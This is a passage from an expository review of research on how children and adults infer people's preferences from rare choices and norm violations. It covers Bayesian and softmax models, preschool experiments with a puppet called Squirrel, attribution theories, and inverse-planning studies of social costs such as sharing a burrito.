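Rarity also depends on the group. If 60% of people in a town strongly liked cream, and their habits were the same as before, half of all customers would take it. Choosing cream would then raise the probability that a customer strongly likes it from 0.60 to 0.96, and choosing black coffee would lower it to 0.24. The two shifts are equal because the two acts are equally common. An observer therefore needs some idea of which group a person belongs to and what its members tend to like. In *Preschoolers use minimal statistical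 information about social groups*, Vélez and Gweon found that four- and five-year-olds, like adults, can infer a new individual's preferences from a little statistical evidence about a group.

If more than two acts are possible, the shifts balance only in total. Let the café also sell tea, which 5% of customers order whether or not they like cream. Of those who strongly like cream, 80% still take it in coffee and 15% drink black coffee. Of everyone else, 5% take cream and 90% drink black coffee. The observer's beliefs then change as follows:

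| Order | How common | Probability of a strong liking afterwards | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee with cream | 12.5% | 0.64 | +0.54 |
| Black coffee | 82.5% | 0.018 | −0.082 |
| Tea | 5% | 0.10 | 0 |

Tea is the rarest order and the only one that leaves the observer's belief unchanged. The three shifts add up to zero when each is multiplied by how common its order is, but the rarest act need not produce the largest shift. When only two acts are possible, the rarer one always shifts belief more, unless neither shifts it at all.

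In an example from Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition*, the rarer choice is much more informative. Rue takes a peach, an apple and an orange instead of a single banana, while Jules takes a single peach instead of an apple, an orange and a banana. If both like all fruit equally, with a utility of 1 for each piece, the softmax rule gives Rue's choice a probability of 0.88 and Jules's 0.12. If a peach has a utility of 4 instead, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.73. Rue's choice is likely either way, but Jules's is about six times as likely if she loves peaches. The chapter also points out that Jules may have made a mistake. An observer of an improbable choice has to consider explanations that would hardly matter for an ordinary one.

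### Five red discs

Children draw inferences like these before they can calculate a probability. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet called Squirrel, who looked into a box and took out five toys of one type, such as red discs. Every child saw the same kind of picks, but the contents of the box differed. Red discs made up all of the toys for one group of children, half for another and only 18% for a third, and the rest were blue flowers. Each child then chose a red disc, a blue flower or a yellow cylinder to give to Squirrel.

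Each child did this twice, with different toys. On average, children gave Squirrel the type he had picked 0.96 times out of 2 when the box had held only that type, 1.29 times when half the toys had been that type, and 1.67 times when only 18% had been. Guessing among three toys would give an average of 0.67. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, Squirrel also played happily with the toys he took out. Children who relied only on his enthusiasm, or on his always picking the same type, would have responded the same way whatever the box held.

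The likelihoods explain the order of the three results. If Squirrel picked at random, and each pick were independent, he would take five red discs in a row from the half-and-half box about once in 32 tries and from the 18% box about once in 5,300. A puppet that strongly preferred red discs would take five from either box nearly every time. Squirrel would take five red discs from a box of only red discs whatever he liked, so those picks give no evidence of a preference.

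In a later replication with fifty more three- and four-year-olds, only those who saw the 18% box chose the target toy more often than chance. The average was 1.22 for that box, 0.63 for the half-and-half box and 0.88 for the uniform one. So there is good evidence that children respond to clearly non-random picks, but weaker evidence that they respond to moderately improbable ones.

### Younger children

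Kushnir and colleagues also tested 20-month-olds. The children tended to hand over the type of toy the person had picked if that type was in the minority, and did so less often if it was more common in the box. To interpret picks this way, a child has to accept that other people's tastes may differ from its own. Repacholi and Gopnik had tested this earlier with an adult who showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, the reverse of most infants' tastes. When she held out her hand for food, broccoli made up 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds and 69% of those from 18-month-olds.

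Ma and Xu combined the two tasks. An adult chose a boring toy six times, either from a box of mostly exciting toys or from a box of only boring ones. Later, 16-month-olds offered her a boring toy 44% of the time if she had passed over exciting toys, and 9% of the time if she had had no alternative. Kayhan, Heil and colleagues (2019), in *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, describe this as weaker evidence than Ma and Xu obtained from two-year-olds. The two-year-olds at first assumed that the adult shared their taste, and stopped assuming it only if her picks looked non-random.

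Kayhan and colleagues looked for the inference as it happened by measuring children's pupils, which widen at unexpected events. A puppet took balls one at a time from a box with four yellow balls for every green one. It ducked out of sight for each pick, so its movements didn't show whether it was choosing. In one condition it produced four green balls and then a yellow one. The yellow ball should surprise a child who had concluded that the puppet wanted green balls, but not a child who thought only about the contents of the box, since most of the balls were yellow. The pupil responses of the 41 two-year-olds in the analysis were consistent with this surprise, but those of 18-month-olds were not.

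In *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) report from looking times that even ten-month-olds attend to statistical information about what people do, and conclude that infants "plausibly" infer an underlying cause when events violate physical probabilities. *Informal statistical inference*, Ryerson University's summary of Ma's research, reports that infants who cannot yet speak expect an intentional agent, not an inanimate object, to cause a regular sequence. Noticing that events are not due to chance alone is a first step towards inferring a preference, but looking times alone do not show that infants go on to infer one.

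It is also unclear how well young children understand proportions. Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (2020), in *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, showed children one box with nine desirable eggs and three empty ones, and another with 16 desirable eggs and 48 empty ones. An experimenter with closed eyes drew one egg from each box and hid it in a cup. The egg from the first box was three times as likely to be desirable, yet only 18 of 34 preschoolers and 17 of 34 twelve-month-olds chose its cup. When one box held only desirable eggs and the other only empty ones, 24 of the 34 preschoolers chose correctly, so most of them understood the procedure. The infants were at chance even then, which makes their result hard to interpret.

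This conflicts with any claim that preschoolers can generally work out probabilities from proportions. It conflicts less with the Squirrel result, because a child can notice that five red discs look odd coming from a box of blue flowers without being able to compare two boxes. Children have also done better on other tasks. In *Young children's use of probabilistic reliability and base-rates in decision-making* (2022), 27 of 64 children chose the machine with the better base rate on every problem, far more than expected by chance, even though they could not see the base rates when choosing. 刘 and 苏 (2026), in *理解不确定性* ("Understanding Uncertainty"), propose that processing quantities and drawing logical inferences are separate components of reasoning about probability. If so, the same child could do well at one task and badly at another.

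### A choice model for Squirrel

Kushnir and colleagues suggested that children infer a preference when Squirrel's picks don't look random. In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* (2009), Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues proposed that children instead estimate how much Squirrel likes each type of toy. Their model assumes that Squirrel picks toys by the softmax rule with a beta of 1. Before any picks, it treats him as equally likely to like or dislike a type of toy, and mild attitudes as more probable than extreme ones. Each pick updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The child then chooses each toy for Squirrel with the probability that he would choose it himself, averaged over his possible preferences.

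The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93. Its one adjustable number was the spread of preferences expected beforehand, and varying it above a low value made little difference. But the model had only three boxes to account for, so a high correlation is not strong evidence for it.

The main mismatch was for the box that held only red discs. Children chose the disc nearly half the time, but the model predicts a third because it treats those picks as uninformative. Lucas and colleagues suggested that Squirrel could have done something other than take toys from the box, in which case taking them is some evidence that he likes them. Adding one unseen alternative to each pick raised the correlation to 0.95. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues later noted in *The Child as Econometrician* (2014) that the children's extra choices of the disc may have been chance, and proposed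 a test. If children are considering unseen alternatives, their bias towards the disc should disappear when it is clear that Squirrel has to pick something.

The 2014 paper also reports an experiment by Hu and colleagues on whether children infer how strong a preference is. Thirty-one preschoolers, mostly aged four, watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C all five times, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had chosen B more often in total, but 86% of the children said that it preferred A to B, so they were not just counting its choices. Lucas and colleagues take this as support for their model, in which only consistent choices indicate a strong preference.

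But five out of five is also less likely by chance (1 in 32) than seven or more out of ten (about 1 in 6). A child who considered only which picks looked less random would also have answered A. Separating the two explanations would require a puppet that chose B over C in, say, 40 cases out of 50. That record is far less likely by chance than five out of five, but suggests a weaker preference. The 2009 paper described a test of this kind.

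The model can also explain why 14-month-olds hand over crackers. An infant who has seen few choices, mostly by relatives with similar tastes, can account for them by assuming that everyone likes the same things. This assumption is simpler than giving each person separate preferences, and Bayes' rule favours it until the infant has seen enough disagreements. Researchers still use this kind of model. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) applies it to choosing whom to learn from, since a learner benefits from copying people who want similar things.

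### Kelley's consensus and abnormal conditions

Social psychologists had been interested in how common behaviour is long before these models. Uttich and Lombrozo count Harold Kelley's covariation model of 1967 among several classic theories that emphasise atypical behaviour. Kelley proposed that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. To explain why Maria takes cream in her coffee at the café, an observer would use three kinds of information:

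- Consensus is whether other customers take cream there too.
- Distinctiveness is whether Maria takes cream only in this café's coffee or in other coffee as well.
- Consistency is whether she takes it there on every visit.

If few other people take cream but Maria takes it everywhere and on every visit, the cause is probably something about Maria. If everyone takes cream at this café, and Maria takes it nowhere else, the cause is probably the coffee, which may be very bitter.

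Consensus corresponds roughly to P(*a*) in Bayes' rule, the overall probability of the act. Kelley's model also compares behaviour across things and occasions, which can show that an uncommon act was a passing whim or a response to something peculiar to the place. However, it does not break P(*a*) down by mental state. When Maria sneezes at the counter and nobody else does, consensus is low and the model correctly attributes the sneeze to something about her, but the cause is a cold rather than a desire or belief.

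Even young children use information of this kind. Preschoolers who see one individual pick out a type of toy attribute the choice to that individual's own taste, but if two individuals make the same choice, they expect others of the same kind to share that taste. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, found that infants apply similar reasoning to themselves. The 83 infants used the pattern of successes and failures across people and objects to judge whether they or the world had caused a failure. Depending on the pattern, they turned to another person or to another object.

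In 1986 Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people explain an event by looking for an abnormal condition. They drew on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book about causation in the law. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, but people name the cigarette as the cause because oxygen is always there. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would name an oxygen leak. On this account, low consensus marks the person as abnormal, high distinctiveness marks the thing the person is responding to, and low consistency marks the occasion.

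Hilton and Slugoski thus explain why people pick one condition as the cause when many were necessary. They also explain why observers often don't need consensus information, because observers already know what is normal. For example, people know without a survey that putting cream in orange juice is odd. But an observer can explain an act without learning much from it. A friend who has known for years that Maria loves cream can explain her order by her unusual taste, and learns almost nothing from seeing it.

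In Hart and Honoré's sense, behaviour can be "abnormal" because it is rare or because it departs from what someone was supposed to do. If flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener rather than the neighbours, even though none of them watered the flowers, because watering them was the gardener's job.

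## Why breaking a rule reveals more than keeping it

Unlike the neighbours, the gardener who let the flowers die was supposed to water them, so his failure to do so needs explaining. Unless he forgot, something else mattered more to him, and an observer can begin to ask what it was.

Uttich and Lombrozo base their rational scientist view on reasoning of this kind, which has five steps:

1. A prescriptive norm gives everyone it applies to a reason to comply.
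2. That reason is enough to explain compliance, so an observer who sees someone comply need not suppose anything more about the person.
3. Someone who breaks the norm had the same reason to comply and acted against it.
4. Some other reason must therefore have outweighed it.
5. So the observer learns that the person ranks something above what the norm requires.

Suppose a guest takes a phone call in the middle of a wedding ceremony. An observer cannot tell whether the guests sitting quietly are moved, bored or distracted, because they would sit quietly in any case. The guest on the phone evidently cares more about the call than about the ceremony and being stared at. His behaviour shows only this preference, not the reason for it. He may have a child in hospital or a bet on a horse race, and the observer has to rely on prior beliefs to judge which is more likely.

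An observer can reach this conclusion without knowing how often people take calls at weddings, whereas the inference about cream in coffee required knowing how common each order was. Someone who knows the rule but has never been to a wedding can work out that most guests will keep their phones off, and that a guest who doesn't probably has a reason.

### Correspondent inference theory

Jones and Davis's 1965 theory already contains much of this argument. They called an inference "correspondent" when the observer describes the person in the same terms as the act and treats that trait as a sufficient explanation (he dominated the meeting because he is dominant). That alone would cover every case of taking behaviour at face value, so they added a comparison with other people. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) paraphrase the definition to say that an inference is more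 correspondent the further the inferred trait lies from what the observer thinks is average. If the observer knows that everyone favours prohibition, they learn nothing about one person from seeing that person vote for it, even though the voter does favour it.

Jones and Harris expected observers to be most confident that an act reflects a person's attitudes when the person seems to have acted freely and the act was improbable beforehand. They cite a 1960 experiment by Steiner and Field, in which the experimenter's accomplice argued for racial segregation in a group discussion. The other members were more confident that he believed in segregation if he seemed to have chosen that role than if the experimenter had assigned it. Gilbert and Malone compare ignoring outside pressures to concluding that a balloon must contain helium because it rises on a windy day.

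In the 1965 version of the theory, Jones and Davis focused on the effects of an act and how socially desirable observers assume those effects to be, more than on the act's probability. Desirability is close to a prescriptive norm, while the prior probability of an act depends on statistical norms. Since people mostly do what others approve of, the two versions usually lead to the same predictions, so researchers could use the theory without deciding which kind of norm was responsible.

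### Submariners and astronauts

Jones, Davis and Gergen tested the basic idea in a 1961 experiment described in the textbook chapter *6.2 Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution*. Participants followed an interview with a man applying for a job. For half of them, he was applying to be a submariner, who has to live close to many other people for a long time. For the other half, he was applying to be an astronaut, who in 1961 could expect to spend days alone in a small capsule. Everyone, including the applicant, understood that a submariner should be an extravert and an astronaut an introvert.

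In the interview, the man described himself as either an extravert ("I would like to be a salesman") or an introvert ("I like to work on my own"). Participants then estimated what percentage of his answers would be extraverted if he were telling the complete truth.

| Job | He said he was extraverted | He said he was introverted |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 91 | 71 |
| Submariner | 71 | 45 |

The two applicants who said what the job called for both scored 71, although one had called himself an extravert and the other an introvert. Participants seem to have largely disregarded both statements. When an applicant claimed the wrong personality for the job, the estimate was 20 points higher or 26 points lower.

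The applicant had a reason to play the part because he wanted the job. That reason is self-interest, not a prescriptive norm, so the experiment supports the general idea that people learn from seeing a reason outweighed, whatever its source. It does not distinguish this idea from an inference based on rarity, because few applicants present themselves as unsuited to the job they are applying for.

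Later work made the result look less general. Messick and Reeder tried to extend it in 1972, but *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* argues that they had varied the person's occupation along with whether he acted in role, and presents evidence that occupation alone could have produced their findings. In *Role Performance and Person Perception*, Colomy and Rhoades found that behaviour in role and out of role was about equally informative, with neither consistently more so. This is plausible because a role usually leaves people a good deal of choice in how they act. For example, a patient can learn something about each of two nurses who follow the same procedure, one gently and the other curtly.

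### Discounting and augmenting

In the early 1970s Harold Kelley stated two principles that match the two halves of Uttich and Lombrozo's argument. Under the discounting principle, observers give less weight to one possible cause of an act when other causes would also have produced it. A norm that requires the act is one such cause, so observers should infer less about the wishes of someone who complies. Under the augmenting principle, observers give more weight to a cause when something else, such as a norm forbidding the act, was working against it.

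Rosenfield and Stephan (1977), in *When discounting fails*, tested both principles using what amounts to a local norm. They had 120 students read a description of a man called Bob and a report of what his encounter group thought about expressing hostility. The students then watched a video in which Bob shouts at another member of the group and calls him stupid. If the augmenting principle holds, the students should have attributed the outburst to Bob's own nature more when the whole group opposed expressing hostility than when only a majority did.

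The group's attitude made almost no difference. Students rated the influence of Bob's nature on a scale from −11 (inhibited his hostility very much) to +11 (facilitated it very much). Those who knew only that he had been in his school's band and choir gave an average rating of 7.5 if the whole group opposed hostility and 7.4 if a majority did. Those who had also read that he was kind and hard to upset averaged 5.7 in both cases.

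In a second experiment, each student read about only Bob or only the group. Rosenfield and Stephan concluded that people may discount and augment only for causes they have no prior information about. This makes some sense, since an observer who knows a man well has less to learn from a single outburst. But reading that someone sang in a choir tells an observer little about him, and a careful observer would still have taken the group's attitude into account. However, the difference between a majority and a unanimous group is fairly small, and the first experiment never compared a group that opposed hostility with one that approved of it while keeping Bob's description the same, which would have been a stronger test.

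### Revising a baseline

Uttich and Lombrozo describe the inference in two stages. Before the agent acts, observers form a baseline view of the agent's mental states and traits (MST1), based on what they know about the agent, the situation and the norms that apply. After seeing the behaviour, they revise this view (MST2). MST1 and MST2 correspond to the prior and the posterior in Bayes' rule, although Uttich and Lombrozo do not assign probabilities to them.

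By default, MST1 includes the assumption that the agent has the attitudes the norms call for. Compliance fits that assumption and leaves MST2 close to MST1, but a violation conflicts with it, so observers have to change something.

One example is a company president who adopts a plan that maximises total sales but reduces sales in one division. At first, observers suppose that the president wants sales in every division to rise or hold steady. After the decision, they have to conclude that the president values that division's sales less than the company's total. They need not conclude that the president wanted the division to do badly.

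Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that people make many everyday predictions directly from norms and infer mental states only when they need to. For example, an observer can predict what a graduation speaker will wear without thinking about the speaker's beliefs or desires.

### The chairman and the doctor

If violations change an observer's view of a person more than compliance does, they should also change the observer's predictions more. Uttich and Lombrozo tested this in their third experiment, with 156 undergraduates at Berkeley.

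They used two stories. In one, by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment, only about profit, and starts the programme. In the other, a senior doctor hears that a treatment will lower a patient's blood pressure and also affect the patient's stomach problems. He says stomach problems are not the team's concern, and starts the treatment.

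Each participant was in one of three conditions. In the violating condition, the environment and the patient's stomach were harmed. In the conforming condition, both benefited. In the baseline condition, participants learned only that there was a chairman or a doctor and what his position was.

Participants then made two predictions about the following month, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The specific prediction was whether the chairman's next decision would help or harm the environment, or whether the doctor's next decision would have good or bad consequences beyond the condition he was treating. The general prediction was whether the man would exceed ethical standards or violate them.

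Predictions were worst after a violation, better after compliance and best at baseline. For the chairman, the violating and conforming conditions differed significantly on both the specific prediction (p < .001) and the general one (p < .05). For the doctor, they did not differ significantly at the 5% level on either the specific prediction (p = .271) or the general one (p = .059), though the general one came close.

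People who saw the chairman harm the environment also expected him to break other ethical standards, so they seem to have inferred something broader than indifference to nature. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that they inferred a trait, such as being evil, or an attitude to norms, such as thinking that the rules don't apply to him.

The results for the doctor's story are weaker, perhaps because the story gives an acceptable reason for the harm. Doctors ought to treat dangerous conditions, and treatments often have side effects. An observer can therefore explain the harm to the patient's stomach by the doctor's duty to lower the patient's blood pressure, without supposing that the doctor has unusual values.

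Compliance also made predictions worse than baseline, which is awkward for the account. Under the balance between two acts described in the last section, harm could lower an observer's opinion of the chairman only if help raised it. Here both lowered it, so if the participants were reasoning coherently, they must have learned something else from the stories. The most likely source is the chairman's remark, in both versions, that he doesn't care at all about the environment. Uttich and Lombrozo similarly suggest that failing to welcome a lucky benefit is itself a norm violation. If so, the "conforming" chairman also broke a norm, and the experiment does not show how much observers learn from compliance alone.

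In the experiment, the chairman who harmed the environment had to choose between it and profit, and he chose profit. The chairman who helped it faced no such choice, because the same programme served both. The lack of conflict, rather than his compliance with the norm, made his decision uninformative about how he ranked them. The experiment left out an important comparison with a chairman who turned down a profitable programme to spare the environment. He too would have complied with the norm, and observers would have learned a good deal about him.

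Finally, the act that broke the norm was also the harmful one, so participants may have responded to the harm. Uttich and Lombrozo tried to separate the two in their second experiment, using stories about a supervillain's henchmen, who are supposed to do as much evil as they can. A henchman whose robbery happens to improve the town's health has violated his gang's norm, so participants should have expected him to do more good in future than other henchmen. They did not, although predictions about people working for a superhero did follow the expected pattern. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that some participants expected the henchman to make up for his lapse with extra harm. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, because it had only 96 participants across 12 conditions.

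### What the argument requires

The argument works only if the norm gave this particular agent a reason to comply, as the gown norm does at graduation but not in a café. Uttich and Lombrozo think observers may use their own norms by default and adopt others when they have evidence that the agent follows different ones. To test whether people make this adjustment, Papadopoulos (2024) gave the agents psychiatric diagnoses, which were meant to change the norms participants applied to them. Participants' ratings of whether a side effect was intentional did not match the predictions of the rational scientist view. This is evidence against the view, but it is not conclusive, because a diagnosis may also change what people think an agent can understand or control.

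The agent must also know about the norm. A tourist who walks to the front of a queue without realising it is one has not weighed anything against the duty to wait. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe Holton's version of the rational account, in which whether an act counts as intentionally breaking or keeping a norm depends partly on what the agent knows. Young children seem to overlook this condition. In research that Uttich and Lombrozo cite, young children predicted that people would follow a norm even if those people did not know of it or wanted to do something else. Older children and adults expect that people will quite often act on their preferences when these conflict with a norm. Without that expectation, it is hard to see a violation as the result of one reason outweighing another.

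Observers need to know the norm too. Someone who doesn't know that guests in a particular house should take off their shoes will see only a person wearing shoes. If most other guests are in socks, the observer may notice that wearing shoes is uncommon there, but will not know that the person had a reason to take them off.

How much an observer can learn also depends on how much a person gives up by complying. Suppose a man finds a wallet in an empty street, with the owner's address in it. If it holds £5 and he keeps it, he evidently cares very little about honesty, and if he returns it we learn almost nothing. If it holds £50,000 and he keeps it, we learn only that honesty is worth less than £50,000 to him, which may be true of many people. If he returns it, we learn that he is unusually honest. So breaking a rule reveals more than keeping it only when the temptation is small compared with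 how much most people care about the rule. Uttich and Lombrozo grant that downsides in general are evidence in much the same way as norm violations, since anyone who accepts a downside must think the benefit outweighs it.

Sometimes a person cannot follow every norm that applies. Uttich and Lombrozo discuss a city planner who adopts a plan that will clean up pollution but increase joblessness, and who says he feels awful about the joblessness. He broke one norm to follow another. Because he has said how he feels, observers don't need to infer a hidden desire from what he did.

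### When the good act is the rare one

The moral norm favours agreeing to donate organs, but agreement is not very common. If only the prescriptive norm matters, an observer learns more from a refusal, because someone who agrees is just complying with the norm. The observer learns more from agreement if what matters is how common a behaviour is and most people have not agreed.

By Bayes' rule, a rare action can reveal more than a common one, even when the rare action follows the norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in five cares strongly about helping strangers, that 80% of these people agree to donate, and that 17.5% of everyone else does. Overall, 30% agree. Learning that someone has agreed raises the probability that they care strongly from 0.20 to 0.53, while learning that they have not lowers it to 0.06. The first change is more than twice the size of the second, even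 though the norm recommends agreeing.

An observer using the outweighed-reason argument can reach the same answer by asking why so few people agree. If people normally do what they think is right unless something deters them, the low rate suggests a deterrent that is easy to overlook, such as having to fill in a form or think about one's own death. If that is enough to stop most people, not agreeing needs no special explanation, and those who agree must have had a reason strong enough to overcome it.

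The prescriptive norm still matters. An observer who knows only that few people agree to donate cannot tell whether donors are generous, eccentric or paid. Knowing that people regard donation as a good deed makes generosity a much more plausible explanation.

Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that in such a case observers may find the morally good act more informative and more readily call it intentional, but they did not test this. A test could keep the moral norm the same and vary only how many people follow it. Some participants would learn that nine in ten residents of a town had agreed to donate, and others that only one in ten had. If observers judge by frequency, they should revise their opinion of a person more for refusing where most agreed, and more for agreeing where most refused. If they judge by the moral norm alone, they should revise it more for refusing in both towns.

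## Norms as costs and constraints in inverse planning

In its standard form, the planning model cannot explain why a student walks round a lawn with a sign telling people to keep off it. The simplest remedy is to count the norm as a cost. A social cost is the discomfort, disapproval or sanction that a person expects from breaking a norm, and the observer subtracts it from the utility of the act:

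U(*a*) = benefit − effort − social cost

The softmax rule and Bayes' rule then work as before.

### The cost of crossing the lawn

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one student in five is in a great hurry. Cutting across the lawn is worth 5 to these students and 1 to the rest, walking around it is worth 0 to everyone, and beta is 1. An observer sees a student cross the lawn and wants to know whether he is in a great hurry.

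If there is no rule about the lawn, a student in a great hurry crosses with probability 0.993 and any other student with probability 0.731, so seeing a student cross raises the probability that he is in a great hurry only from 0.20 to 0.25. If the sign is up and ignoring it has a social cost of 4, the utility of crossing falls to 1 for students in a great hurry and to −3 for the others. Their probabilities of crossing become 0.731 and 0.047 respectively, and seeing a student cross raises the probability of a great hurry from 0.20 to 0.79. Seeing him go round lowers it to 0.07 with the sign and to below 0.01 without it.

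| Social cost of crossing | Students who cross | Probability of a great hurry after crossing | After going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.93 | 0.19 |

As the cost rises, obeying the sign becomes weaker evidence about whether a student is in a hurry. At a cost of 8 nearly everyone goes round, and a student who does so is about as likely to be in a hurry as any other student. Crossing becomes stronger evidence of a hurry, but only up to a limit, because the cost is the same for both kinds of student. A student in a great hurry is never more than about 55 times as likely to cross as one who is not, so the posterior levels off at about 0.93.

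The second row describes a weak norm that most people break. There, going round changes the observer's belief more than crossing does, even though crossing is the violation.

When a norm requires an act, such as wearing a gown at graduation, the model likewise subtracts the cost of violating it from the utility of not doing the act. If students were supposed to cross the lawn, and staying off it had a cost of 4, seeing a student cross would leave the probability of a great hurry at 0.20.

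### Strong desire or little regard for the rule

So far every student has felt the same social cost. Economists usually let it vary from person to person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a person's utility falls by

γᵢ(cᵢ − c\*)²

Here c\* is what the norm prescribes, cᵢ is what person *i* does, and γᵢ is how sensitive that person is to the norm. Squaring the difference makes a large departure much more costly than a small one. The cost is psychological, for example guilt, shame or embarrassment.

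A violation is good evidence of a strong desire only if most people respect the norm. If sensitivity to the norm varies, a student who crosses the lawn may be in a great hurry or may not care about signs. Suppose that half of all students feel the full cost of 4 and half feel none, whether or not they are in a hurry. Crossing then raises the probability of a great hurry only to 0.36, but it raises the probability that the student doesn't care about signs from 0.50 to 0.81. If only one student in ten doesn't care about signs, crossing raises the probability of a great hurry to 0.62 and the probability that the student doesn't care from 0.10 to 0.32.

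This may explain why people who read about the chairman harming the environment also expected him to violate other ethical standards. A strong desire for profit predicts further violations where they are profitable, while low sensitivity to norms predicts violations in a wider range of situations.

The penalty for breaking a norm can also depend on what other people do. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) models the penalty as coming from the people who keep the norm, for instance through shunning, so it grows with their number. Someone who breaks two norms may also face a penalty from people who keep both that is larger than the two separate penalties combined. In this model, a statistical norm affects the penalty for breaking a prescriptive one. Where many students cross the lawn, crossing is less embarrassing, so an observer has less reason to think that anyone who crosses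 is in a hurry.

### Sharing a burrito

A social cost explains little if researchers can set it to whatever value fits the data. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, tied it to the relationship between two people. Taking bites from the same burrito is easy for a couple and awkward for two colleagues, who could avoid the awkwardness by going to fetch a knife. The model has two kinds of cost:

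cost of an action = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − *I*)^γ

Risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, regardless of who they are. *I* is how intimate their relationship is, from 0 (formal) to 1 (intimate). γ determines how discomfort declines as intimacy grows, and here it has nothing to do with sensitivity to norms. If an action has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1, a pair with an intimacy of 0.1 has a discomfort of 0.72, and a pair with an intimacy of 0.9 has a discomfort of 0.08. The model weights effort and discomfort, subtracts them from the value of the food to the pair, and applies the softmax rule. It treats the pair as a single agent, so it cannot represent someone who shares reluctantly.

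Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Each participant read 16 stories about two people. In the food stories, the pair either did not share, shared with little contact (by fetching a knife), or shared with close contact (by biting from the same burrito). Participants gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did, and the researchers analysed the change.

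In earlier tests of inverse planning, researchers usually listed the agent's options themselves. Here a language model, Llama 3.3, generated alternatives to what the pair did, typically two to four, and scored each action for risk, effort and how well it achieved the goal.

In the first two experiments, participants knew the relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food. They inferred more desire from sharing when the relationship was formal, and less desire from declining to share when it was intimate. As in the lawn example, acting is more informative when the social cost is high, and abstaining is more informative when it is low. Participants also inferred how far away a knife was if the story left this out. When the pair bit from the same burrito, participants were more inclined to think that a knife was hard to get if the relationship was formal. So people may explain an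 awkward act by an obstacle as well as by a strong desire.

The next two experiments reversed the question by telling participants how much the pair wanted the food and asking about their relationship. Biting from the same burrito suggested intimacy, but less so if the two were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The last two experiments found the same patterns with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a lip balm or a sleeping bag, or comparing salaries.

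The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at 0.991 when the relationship was known, 0.987 when participants had to infer it, and 0.988 for the stories without food. Judgments from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half at about 0.997, so the model accounted for almost all the explainable variation in the averages.

Two reduced models did much worse. The standard planning model, which left out discomfort, inferred almost the same desire whatever the relationship and could not infer the relationship at all. The model with only discomfort correctly treated close contact as evidence of intimacy, but it did not predict that hunger or a missing knife would weaken that evidence, and it could not infer desire.

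Some of these failures were inevitable, since a model without relationships cannot infer one. The stronger evidence is that people weighed discomfort against hunger and effort, which neither reduced model could reproduce. The weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgments in the other stories at 0.977, which is further evidence because the researchers could not have tuned the weights to those stories.

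After looking at the model's errors, the researchers gave more weight to certain alternatives when predicting judgments about intimacy and the physical setting. They did not do this for judgments of desire, which are the most relevant here. They also instructed the language model to answer as an ordinary American adult, but in many places sharing a dish with a new acquaintance isn't awkward. Chen and colleagues suggest that intimacy may reduce discomfort everywhere, while cultures differ over which actions count as risky.

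### Inferring an unstated norm

These participants already knew American manners. A visitor to a cafeteria abroad may not know whether people there are supposed to return their trays, and has to learn by watching. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people think of a norm as a constraint that applies to everyone in a setting, while desires belong to individuals. An observer can then combine observations of different people to infer the norm, but not to infer what any one person wants.

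Suppose there is no sign by the lawn, and the observer thinks it equally likely that crossing is allowed or that it is forbidden, with a cost of 4 for anyone who crosses. If the first student she sees crosses, the probability that he is in a great hurry rises to 0.36, and the probability of a rule falls from 0.50 to 0.19. If she has instead seen three students go round, the probability of a rule is already 0.98. When a fourth student then crosses, the probability that he is in a great hurry rises to 0.75, and the probability of a rule falls only to 0.93. She learned little about the three students who went round, but because they had convinced her that there was a rule, she can infer much more from the fourth student's crossing.

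This depends on treating the norm as a cost. If it were a constraint that nobody could break, a single crossing would prove there was no rule, and the probability that the agent was in a great hurry would rise only to 0.25. Observers can learn about an agent's desires from a violation only if they think people sometimes break the norm.

Tan and Ong tested their proposal with 200 participants and two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table, and Casey, who has seen this, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street and Darcy may object. Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were beforehand, and how likely each action would be with or without them. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several models and compared the models' results with other participants' judgments after the action. The table gives the correlations.

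| What the model assumes | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

A violation made participants less sure that the norm existed, and an objection from a bystander made them surer again. Participants also thought that a norm changes what people want, and affects what they do even if their desires stay the same. These judgments support the first model, as does the littering story. The tray story does not support it, because two other models fitted better and a model with desires alone fitted just as well as the first. Many participants were already sure of these familiar norms, so compliance could hardly make them surer.

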